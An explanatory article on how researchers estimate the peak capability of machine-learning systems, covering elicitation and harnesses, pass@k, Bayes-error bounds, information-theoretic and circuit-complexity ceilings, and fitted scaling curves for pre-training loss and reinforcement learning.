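# Estimating the peak capability of a machine-learning system

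## What peak capability means and why a score does not show it

The peak capability of a machine-learning system is the best performance it can reach on a task under the most favourable conditions allowed. The peak depends on what those conditions include, so a language model that may write and run code can have a higher peak at arithmetic than the same model without tools. AI developers and government testers want to know this maximum mainly for safety decisions, since a system that usually fails at a harmful task may still succeed with better instructions or more time. Researchers cannot measure this maximum directly. They have scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, but a score records only what one system did under one set of conditions.

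Suppose a language model correctly answers 460 of the 500 questions on a science benchmark, a score of 92%. Researchers use the word "ceiling", meaning a level that performance cannot pass, for four different limits, and each would be a different explanation for the 40 wrong answers. The score alone therefore does not show that the model has reached its ceiling.

### Four ceilings behind one score

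The model's ceiling is the best that one fixed set of weights can do, weights being the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. The 92% score may be well below that ceiling. Perhaps the testers asked for an immediate answer, and the model would have solved 25 of the 40 questions with a page of working. Trying to close such gaps is called elicitation, which means getting the best performance from a given model through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (a little extra training for the purpose). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, says the reported gains are comparable to those from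 using five to twenty times as much compute in training.

Much of elicitation concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs its steps. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of such software on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair of one model and one harness, so changing the harness creates a different agent even if the weights stay the same. Programmers also call the program that runs a benchmark a harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, distinguishes the agent harness, which works during the task, from the evaluation harness, which marks the result afterwards. Testers must also set the inference budget, the amount of compute, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that the model may use on a task.

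The harness and the number of attempts allowed can affect a model's score more than anything else. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. The model exploited 5% of them in the benchmark's original setup. With a new harness from another team, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The original score therefore understated the model's peak capability on this test by 95 percentage points.

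Now suppose that no prompt or tool recovers the 40 questions, because this model never learned the chemistry they call for. A larger sibling might have. The family's ceiling is the level that performance approaches as developers apply the same recipe at greater size or with more training. To estimate it, researchers plot the scores of several family members against training compute and fit a curve, often a logistic curve. This is an S-shape that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out:

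score = L / (1 + e^(−r(x − m)))

Here x is the scale of the model (usually the logarithm of its training compute), m is the midpoint of the climb, r sets the steepness, and L is the asymptote, which the curve approaches but never reaches. If the fit for the invented family gives L = 97%, then scale accounts for five of the missing eight points, and the other three would remain however large the models grew. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits such S-curves to estimate how high models can score with a given amount of pre-training compute, after their later rounds of training.

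A fitted asymptote is reliable only if the data cover enough of the curve. The early part of a logistic curve looks like exponential growth, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, cautions that when only that part is available, small differences in the data give wildly different asymptotes. METR also uses a logistic curve to estimate a model's time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve to the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

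A third explanation of the 40 errors has nothing to do with the model or its relatives. Some questions may not contain enough information to settle the answer, as when a question asks for the boiling point of water and leaves out the pressure. The task's ceiling is the best that any system could do, of any size or design, given what the input reveals. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper, defines it as

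R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer before anyone sees the question, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the question removes. Suppose eight answers are equally likely at the outset and the question narrows them to two. The initial uncertainty is 3 bits, the question removes 2 of them, and R* is two thirds. The best possible system would still be right only half the time, so R* is a share of information and does not translate directly into a test score. Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that extra context would close (state the pressure, and the boiling point follows) and a part that nothing closes, because the right answer depends on taste. The task's ceiling therefore also moves with the conditions, at least until all the relevant context is in the question.

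Errors in the answer key also affect the score. If the key is wrong on 30 of the 500 questions, a system that answers everything correctly scores 94%, and only one that reproduces the key's mistakes can score higher. That 94% is the test's ceiling, the highest score a test allows to a system that does the task properly. Even a test without errors has a ceiling of 100%, and it becomes less useful before systems reach it, because the best systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. This is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when chance alone could account for the differences among its top models and their scores are close to the highest level anyone has observed. It uses "stagnation" for scores that bunch together lower down, which later models may break. On a 500-question test, a rival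 at 94% would not be reliably better than the model at 92%, because the usual 95% margin for the difference between two such scores is about 3 points.

Any of these explanations, or any mixture of them, could account for the 92%. To tell them apart, testers would have to rerun the model with more elicitation, test a larger model from the same family, and have experts check the 40 questions and their official answers. Published results often omit even basic test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that test language models. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21% disclosed whether the testers had turned the reasoning on. They regard a capability claim that omits the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration.

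### One attempt or a hundred

Even with the weights, harness and budget fixed, a model need not have one result per question. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Researchers handle this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

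pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a problem on which each attempt has a 2% chance. Pass@1 is 2%. Pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

The formula assumes separate draws from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so it does not cover a model that reads its own failed attempts before trying again. It also applies to only one problem at a time. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out that pass@k on a whole benchmark is an average of many such curves. If the average pass@1 is 2%, a hundred attempts raise the score to 87% when every problem has a 2% chance of being solved, but leave it at 2% when the model always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others. Real models fall between these two cases. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time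 on around a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Nor do testers know p; they have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Simply putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low a figure on average, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which supplies the standard remedy. Make n attempts, at least as many as k, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains no correct answer:

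pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct answers in 200 attempts, the simple method puts pass@100 at 87% and this one puts it at 94%.

Whether the capability of the model in the example is 2% or 87% depends on whether correct answers can be identified. If the problem is a programming task with a complete set of automatic checks, a short script can collect 100 answers, run the checks on each and return one that passes. The model and the checks together then solve the problem 87% of the time, which fairly describes what they can do with 100 attempts. Without the checks, a user has 100 answers that probably include a correct one, but no way to tell which it is, and an answer picked at random is correct only 2% of the time.

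Many real checks are imperfect, and when correct answers are rare, even a small flaw can make most accepted answers wrong. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If about 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct, it would accept those 20 and about 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of the accepted answers would be right. With no check at all, pass@k can become meaningless, because someone who knows nothing and guesses among four options has a pass@10 of 94%.

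Sometimes the result of an attempt shows whether it was correct. An intruder who tries 100 ways into a computer network finds out which one worked, and if failed attempts have few consequences, the network's owner should worry about the 87% figure. A nurse who asks for a dose and has to act on the reply should go by the 2%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability in terms of reliable success, counting a task as within a model's reach only if the chance of success exceeds a set threshold, so as to exclude lucky guesses. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the American standards agency, similarly recommends measuring reliability separately from capability, since one successful run may be luck. Pass@1 and pass@100 are both legitimate but measure different things, and a statement of peak capability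 has to include whether the system or its user can recognise a correct attempt.

### Why anyone wants the maximum

Tests are better at showing what a system can do than what it cannot. One genuine success proves that the system can do the task under at least one set of conditions, which gives a lower bound on its maximum capability. Arguing that a system is safe because it cannot do something requires an upper bound, a value that the maximum cannot exceed under any conditions its users might create. Barnett and Thiergart observe that safety cases, the structured arguments that an AI system is safe, often infer "it probably cannot cause harm that way" from "it did not show the capability". AI developers have used such reasoning in deciding whether to release their models.

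Even a long run of failures does not show that a model can't do a task. Suppose a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt would do that about one time in twenty, so at the usual level of confidence the testers can rule out only success rates above roughly 3%. At a 3% rate, another 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. The calculation also applies only to the prompt, harness and budget the testers used. A different harness can change the success rate, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

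The requirement is slightly weaker for deliberate misuse, because the relevant maximum is what a human attacker could get out of the model. If testers were better at elicitation than any attacker, their results would give a usable upper limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for about as much elicitation as a motivated bad actor would do, but concedes that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop.

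Researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish the missing upper bound. Some, including Majumdar, would derive it before any testing, from the information in the task or the way a model is built. Others fit a curve to the results of successively larger or later models and take its asymptote as the ceiling. Sceptics, including Barnett and Thiergart, regard every score as a lower bound and see no way for current testing methods to establish more than that. Others suspect that most reported ceilings are limits of the tests, and that harder or cleaner tests would show the same systems' performance still diverging.

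## The case for deriving the ceiling from the task or the architecture

Suppose a tenth of the X-rays in a test look exactly the same whether or not the bone is broken, and the two cases are equally common. Any system will get about half of those X-rays wrong, and so about 5% of the whole test, regardless of the model's size or the prompt. Someone who knew this about the X-rays could calculate a ceiling of 95% without running a model, whereas failed tests cannot establish this kind of upper bound.

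### Bayes error

The Bayes error of a task is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, given the information in the inputs. For a task with two possible answers, let c be the probability that the positive answer is right for a particular input. The best classifier picks the more likely answer, which is wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all inputs.

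The difficulty is that nobody knows c. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart, in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), found a way round this with a very simple classifier, which labels each new item by copying the label of the most similar item in its collection. With unlimited data the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the new item, so its label is a second draw with the same probabilities. The copied label is wrong whenever the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2c(1 − c). If B is the Bayes error and R_NN is the classifier's long-run error rate, averaging over all inputs gives

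B ≤ R_NN ≤ 2B(1 − B)

If the nearest-neighbour error settles at 10%, the left-hand inequality puts the Bayes error at no more than 10%, and the right-hand one puts it at no less than (1 − √0.8)/2, or about 5.3%. No classifier can then exceed about 94.7% accuracy on the task, so a team whose model already scores 94% has at most about 0.7 points left to gain. The weakness is that the inequalities use the long-run error, and in a real collection of photographs, each with thousands of pixels, the nearest neighbour may not be very near.

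*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the lowest possible error rate without using a classifier. The method takes a sample of inputs, obtains the probability c that each belongs to the positive class, and averages min(c, 1 − c). If four images have probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20, the terms are 0.01, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, and the estimate is about 18%. The method does not need the images, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence without storing patient records. With exact probabilities for 10,000 inputs, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

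Exact probabilities are not available, so Ishida and colleagues used votes from human labellers. About 50 people had labelled each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the ten classes into two, in four different ways, and compared the estimated Bayes error with the error of a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network. The network's error was lower than the estimated minimum in all four cases.

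The researchers first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test images. Its error rose on a version of the test without duplicates from the training data, and rose further on a fresh set of images, but stayed below the estimate. The labels explained the discrepancy. CIFAR-10's creators had collected photographs by search term and shrunk them to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the 50 voters saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure what they showed. When the researchers scored the network against labels drawn from the voters, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimate. The ceiling for the same images therefore depended on whose labels counted as correct.

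Ishida and colleagues collected the votes themselves for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They estimated a Bayes error of 3.48%. An ordinary network had an error of 3.85%, which leaves little room for improvement. They also used reviewers' scores to estimate the Bayes error of predicting whether ICLR, a machine-learning conference, would accept a paper. The estimates ranged from 6.8% to 9.6% between 2017 and 2023, assuming that the scores determine a paper's probability of acceptance and that the decision is otherwise random.

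Estimates of the Bayes error based on votes are too low on average, which makes the ceiling look higher than it is. For example, two people voting on an image that is truly fifty-fifty will agree half the time, so the average of min(c, 1 − c) is 25% when it should be 50%. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 votes per image, the original bound on this bias was 0.557, which is uninformative because the Bayes error of a two-class task cannot exceed 0.5. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) lowered the bound to 0.00276. That is still more than five times the Vision Transformer's error of 0.0005 on the same images, so the bound is too loose to show whether the network has reached its ceiling.

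More votes would not help if the voters were looking at the wrong images. For such cases Ushio and colleagues use isotonic calibration. They sort the items by the voters' confidence, then replace the confidences with the probabilities that best fit the actual labels without decreasing as confidence rises. With enough data this gives the true Bayes error, provided the voters' confidences rank the items correctly.

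Calibrated labels can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If anyone can tell two equally common classes apart, the true Bayes error is zero. A labeller who gives every item a 50% chance of being positive is still perfectly calibrated, because half the items are positive, but the estimated error is 50%. In tests on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, calibrated estimates were far more plausible than raw ones, though one rival method put the minimum error on Fashion-MNIST well above that of a network the researchers had just trained. The theory so far covers only tasks with two classes.

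### From labels to language

Majumdar extends the idea to generated text with R*, the reliability ceiling, which is the share of the uncertainty about the right answer that the prompt removes. No model can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size or design. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source. A model computes its output from the prompt, perhaps with some random sampling, so the output cannot contain more information about the right answer than the prompt did.

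A second theorem covers added context, such as retrieved documents or the output of a tool. If C is the added material, the ceiling rises by I(C;Y|X)/H(Y), the share of the original uncertainty that C removes once the prompt is known. Suppose sixteen replies are equally likely before the request is known, or 4 bits of uncertainty, and the request removes 2 of those bits, so the ceiling is 50%. Of the remaining 2 bits, one depends on a document the user forgot to attach and the other on taste. Attaching the document raises the ceiling to 75%, and no other context can raise it further.

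The proof assumes that a model gets all its information from its input. Facts memorised in training come from the weights, so for factual questions the ceiling depends on whether the analyst treats those facts as part of the task.

To get from R* to a failure rate, Majumdar uses the bound

failure rate ≥ (H(Y) − log 2N) / (L log V) − R*

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, and N is the largest number of reference answers that a single output could match. Take 100-token answers at 16 bits per token, or 1,600 bits in all, with H(Y) at 800 bits and log 2N at 160. If R* is 10%, every model must fail at least 30% of the time. If R* is 50%, the formula gives minus 10%, which rules nothing out.

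The bound is also most restrictive for tasks like poetry, where few people need one. It rules nothing out when the input fully determines the answer, as with arithmetic, formal proofs and code written to a complete specification, because R* is then 100%. That is a serious drawback for safety work, because whether a program breaks into a particular computer is a matter of fact, and an intruder can often query the machine for missing details.

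The evidence for these ceilings is indirect, since nobody can observe them and Majumdar leaves open how to estimate them from a finite sample. He compared the top scores on different kinds of benchmark. On most writing benchmarks, the best models had similar scores, well below full marks. On the mathematics benchmarks where the best models had similar scores, the top scores were all near perfect. The theory predicts this pattern, but inconsistent marking of the writing would also produce it, as would a weakness that current models share and later ones may not.

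*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes between making fuller use of a system's existing information and tools, as more reasoning does, and giving it new ones. A new document or program can add information or tools and so change the limit itself.

Liu also describes how to place a system's capability between an inner and an outer bound. Testers fix a finite list of inputs, a finite list of possible actions and a budget. A policy gives the probability of each action on each input. The inner bound consists of the policies testers have obtained from the system and random mixtures of them. For the outer bound, testers choose many scoring rules, establish a score that the system cannot beat under each one, and exclude every policy that would beat it. If the two bounds are close, they also give a narrow range for the system's best possible score under a new scoring rule on the same inputs.

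The outer bound requires, for each scoring rule, a policy that testers know is close to the best the system can manage. Elicitation does not provide that knowledge, so the method cannot rule out a better prompt.

The number of tests is another obstacle. Even for ten yes-or-no questions, Liu's formula gives more than 10^22 as the number of scoring rules that would guarantee an outer bound within 0.1 of the truth. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but open-ended use is harder still. If the thousand most common requests make up 60% of what users ask, a thousand tests can leave an average error of 0.2 in the estimated probability of an action, half the untested share. If no request ever recurs exactly, the worst-case error stays at 0.5 after any number of tests. This result allows for behaviour on one request revealing nothing about behaviour on another. Testers usually assume otherwise,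 and would need to justify that assumption.

Liu tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and did not try to reconstruct the bounds in full. In one experiment, pairs of questions had identical visible text but opposite answers. The model scored 50% with or without extended reasoning, as any system must if it gives both questions in a pair the same answer. A comparison of tools was more informative. With a restricted interpreter (the program that carries out the model's instructions), the model succeeded on one of sixteen tasks with extended reasoning and none without it. With an interpreter the model could extend, it succeeded on all sixteen with extended reasoning and two without it.

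The main objection to calculated ceilings is that each applies to a fixed system on a fixed task with known probabilities, and people keep changing the system. A user who connects a model to a search engine has built a different system with a different bound. One reply is that peak capability always depends on the conditions allowed, and a company that controls a model's documents and tools can keep those conditions fixed. The unknown probabilities are a harder problem. Fifty people can vote on whether a thumbnail shows a frog, but no poll could give the probability that each possible paragraph is the right reply to a request.

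### What one pass cannot compute

Limits derived from a model's architecture hold regardless of its training data or prompt. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add more rounds of computation in sequence. For example, a model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds per new token for an input of either ten or ten thousand tokens.

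William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can reproduce any single pass of this kind, provided the network stores its numbers with limited precision. TC0 circuits have a fixed depth, a size that grows only polynomially with the input, and gates that take a majority vote. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results on transformers that answer without intermediate steps place them within TC0.

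In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. Their main example uses the group A5, a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects. The task is like following five cups through a long series of shuffles and reporting the final order. By their account, the ceiling approaches 1 in 60, the same as guessing, as the series gets longer. For TC0 circuits, this figure depends on TC0 being weaker than a slightly larger class called NC1, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

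Small transformers behaved as predicted. Those that He and colleagues trained to write down the running result after each shuffle solved series of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these results before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer without writing down intermediate results solved short series, but their accuracy collapsed at a length that increased with the number of layers.

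The researchers also erased the reasoning steps of open reasoning models on AIME and MATH-500, two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows how heavily those models rely on their reasoning steps, but it does not establish the ceiling for these problems, which is unknown. A model trained to work in steps may do badly without them even if another model could answer in a single pass.

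Written working gets round the depth limit because the model reads each token it has produced before producing the next, so a thousand tokens of working take a thousand passes in sequence. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analysed how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises one result as showing that, if the number of steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The shuffled cups are an easy example. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

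These theorems show that suitable weights exist, though training may not find them. But for a model with no limit on its output length, the architecture imposes no ceiling below that of computers in general. The one-pass limit is still useful where a developer can force a model to answer immediately. Even then, it applies only to inputs beyond some unspecified length, and we can't use it to calculate how many shuffles an 80-layer model could follow.

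## The case for reading the ceiling off a fitted curve

Measurements can give a number for an actual 80-layer model, which theorems about circuits cannot. A developer fits a curve to the results of several small models built with the same recipe and takes its asymptote as the family's ceiling. The developer doesn't need to know the task's true probabilities. Developers already use such curves to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat, and the curves have often predicted the next, larger model well. The asymptote lies far beyond the next model, and estimates of it are much less secure.

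### The loss that remains

The best-studied curves describe pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss measures its error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "chocolate" after the first three words. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. A lower loss means better prediction, so a ceiling on the family's ability appears as a minimum value of its loss.

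In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the irreducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are so small, halving the size term takes a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

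The team used its results to choose the size of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a size term of 0.08, a data term of 0.16 and a total loss of 1.94. If the formula is right, a larger model and more data could have lowered that loss by at most 0.25.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. This would make it the counterpart in next-token prediction of the Bayes error in classification. Some of that uncertainty is real, since nobody could be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is". But the fit cannot confirm the interpretation, because E includes every error that neither size nor data reduces. If a defect in the recipe adds the same error to models of all sizes, that error is included in E too, and a better recipe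 could go below the fitted floor. E is therefore an estimate of the family's limit, and the task's limit may be lower.

### How firmly the data fix the floor

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from the plots in Hoffmann's paper. The published formula fitted the reconstructed data badly and disagreed with two other methods in that paper. They found two causes. The program that searched for the best coefficients had stopped too early, and the published coefficients were rounded enough to bias the formula's predictions.

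The corrected fit puts the asymptote, E, at 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the two formulas predict almost the same loss, 1.94 with the original and 1.97 with the corrected one. But under the original formula, more size and data could lower that loss by up to 0.25, while under the corrected one they could lower it by only 0.16, more than a third less. The corrected formula has a higher asymptote and a data term that shrinks faster, and these two changes nearly cancel out over the range of models that anyone had trained. A fitting error that hardly affected predictions for real models could therefore move the asymptote a long way.

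The original paper's confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 experiments, whereas Hoffmann's team probably ran fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a paper on recovering data from published charts, repeats the check with 115 points from the original figure. It recalculates the interval for the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as the compute budget to the power a. The new interval is about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported 0.001.

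The best estimate of *a* stayed at about 0.50, so the paper's main practical advice to developers, to increase model size and training data in step, still held. That advice depends on how the size and data terms trade off across the model sizes tested. *E* describes a model of infinite size, and the same measurements constrain it far less.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

For years, outsiders had no comparable loss figures for the leading commercial models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supplied some in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives results for OpenAI's base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained further, on text from the company's codebase that had been kept out of the training data.

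Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. GPT-4 reached about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

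All these losses are far below Hoffmann's floor of 1.69. They are compatible with it because program code is more predictable than general text, and the two teams divided their text into tokens differently. A value of E applies only to the kind of text used to measure it.

Pachocki argues that this one number describes the general ability that later training draws on. Benchmarks stop being informative as models improve (GPT-4 largely saturated the tests used at the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3), but he expects the loss to remain informative. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a stated milestone, such as developing a successor to checking a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to between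 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

OpenAI also concedes in the post that it does not know the floor, which is the entropy of its test text, though it does not expect a loss of zero to be possible. Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly near the floor, but he expects each small gain there to bring a larger improvement in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, a drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the loss that could still be removed, and an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. If the floor were 0.30, the shares would be 12% and 17%. Working out how close the models are to the limit therefore requires knowing the floor, which the series does not contain.

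A reader also cannot work out the floor from the published chart, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute, which a scaling law requires. The choice of axis matters in this case. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the series of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

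Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An analyst who thought this plateau was the approach to an asymptote would have put the floor close to GPT-4's 0.91, but OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.80. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. This account is partly guesswork from public remarks, but it fits OpenAI's own, which attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Progress over time can stop because a company has not managed to train a larger model, and the law of Hoffmann and colleagues would not predict any improvement in that case.

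Some also doubt the measurements. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not allow for a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 900, but its average rises to 1.00, so changing the tokenizer could hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole series is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

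Anthropic answered with its own curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that other measures would have to make up for them. He also stresses that the loss does not depend on the next stage of training, which has its own scaling curves.

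### Curves for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model marks the answers, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Researchers usually track the share of correct answers, which starts above zero and cannot exceed 100%, so an S-shaped curve suits it better than Hoffmann's formula. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit

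r_C = r_0 + (A − r_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r_0 is the score before reinforcement learning, and r_C is the score after an amount of compute C. A is the asymptote, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, with A at 60%, B at 1 and C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 90,000.

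The formula separates how fast a recipe improves a model from the highest performance the recipe can reach. A developer who looks only at early results may pick the recipe with the lower ceiling. For example, suppose two recipes both start at 20% and have a B of 1. The first has an asymptote A of 55% and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours, and the second has 65% and 16,000. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the first scores about 38% and the second 29%. The second overtakes the first at 38,000 GPU-hours and is about five points ahead at 100,000. Khatri and colleagues show a pair of curves that cross in the same way, and advise developers to start by choosing whatever raises A and to work on speed afterwards.

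The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters and tested it on held-out mathematics problems. They compared design choices in shorter runs and combined the best ones in a recipe they call ScaleRL. Then they used it to train one model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run. Its asymptote was about 61%, and three repeated runs of the recipe suggested a margin of about two points either way.

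That is good evidence that the curve can predict the effect of doubling compute, but weaker evidence about the asymptote, which the run did not reach. The two-point margin covers only the variation between runs, and it holds only if the S-curve is still the right shape at untried compute budgets.

Some choices changed the asymptote, and others mainly changed how quickly training approached it. The order of the training problems and the method of averaging the loss over the model's answers hardly affected the asymptote. But a small change in arithmetic, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers, raised the fitted asymptote from 52% to 61%. Before that change, a careful analyst would have reported a ceiling of 52%, which was correct for the recipe but nine points too low for the same starting model.

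*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to include this work, reports that longer answers and larger batches (the number of attempts the model learns from in each step) also raise A but slow early progress. Model size matters most. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network on each token, matched and then surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A fitted A is therefore the limit of one starting model under one recipe. The curve would look the same whether such training adds abilities or brings out existing ones, which is a separate dispute.

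### From loss to task performance

The reinforcement-learning curves predict a test score directly. Pre-training curves predict loss, which a company or regulator must convert into a test score to know whether a model can write a working program. That conversion is weaker than the loss prediction, which has had some striking successes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, using the formula L = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is an irreducible loss.

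*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) does not use loss, and it avoids the cost of training a series of models by using about a hundred that others had already released. Ruan and colleagues collected the models' scores on standard benchmarks and found that a few underlying dimensions of capability explained nearly all the variation in the scores. Within a model family, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. A second, S-shaped fit relates capability to the score on a harder task.

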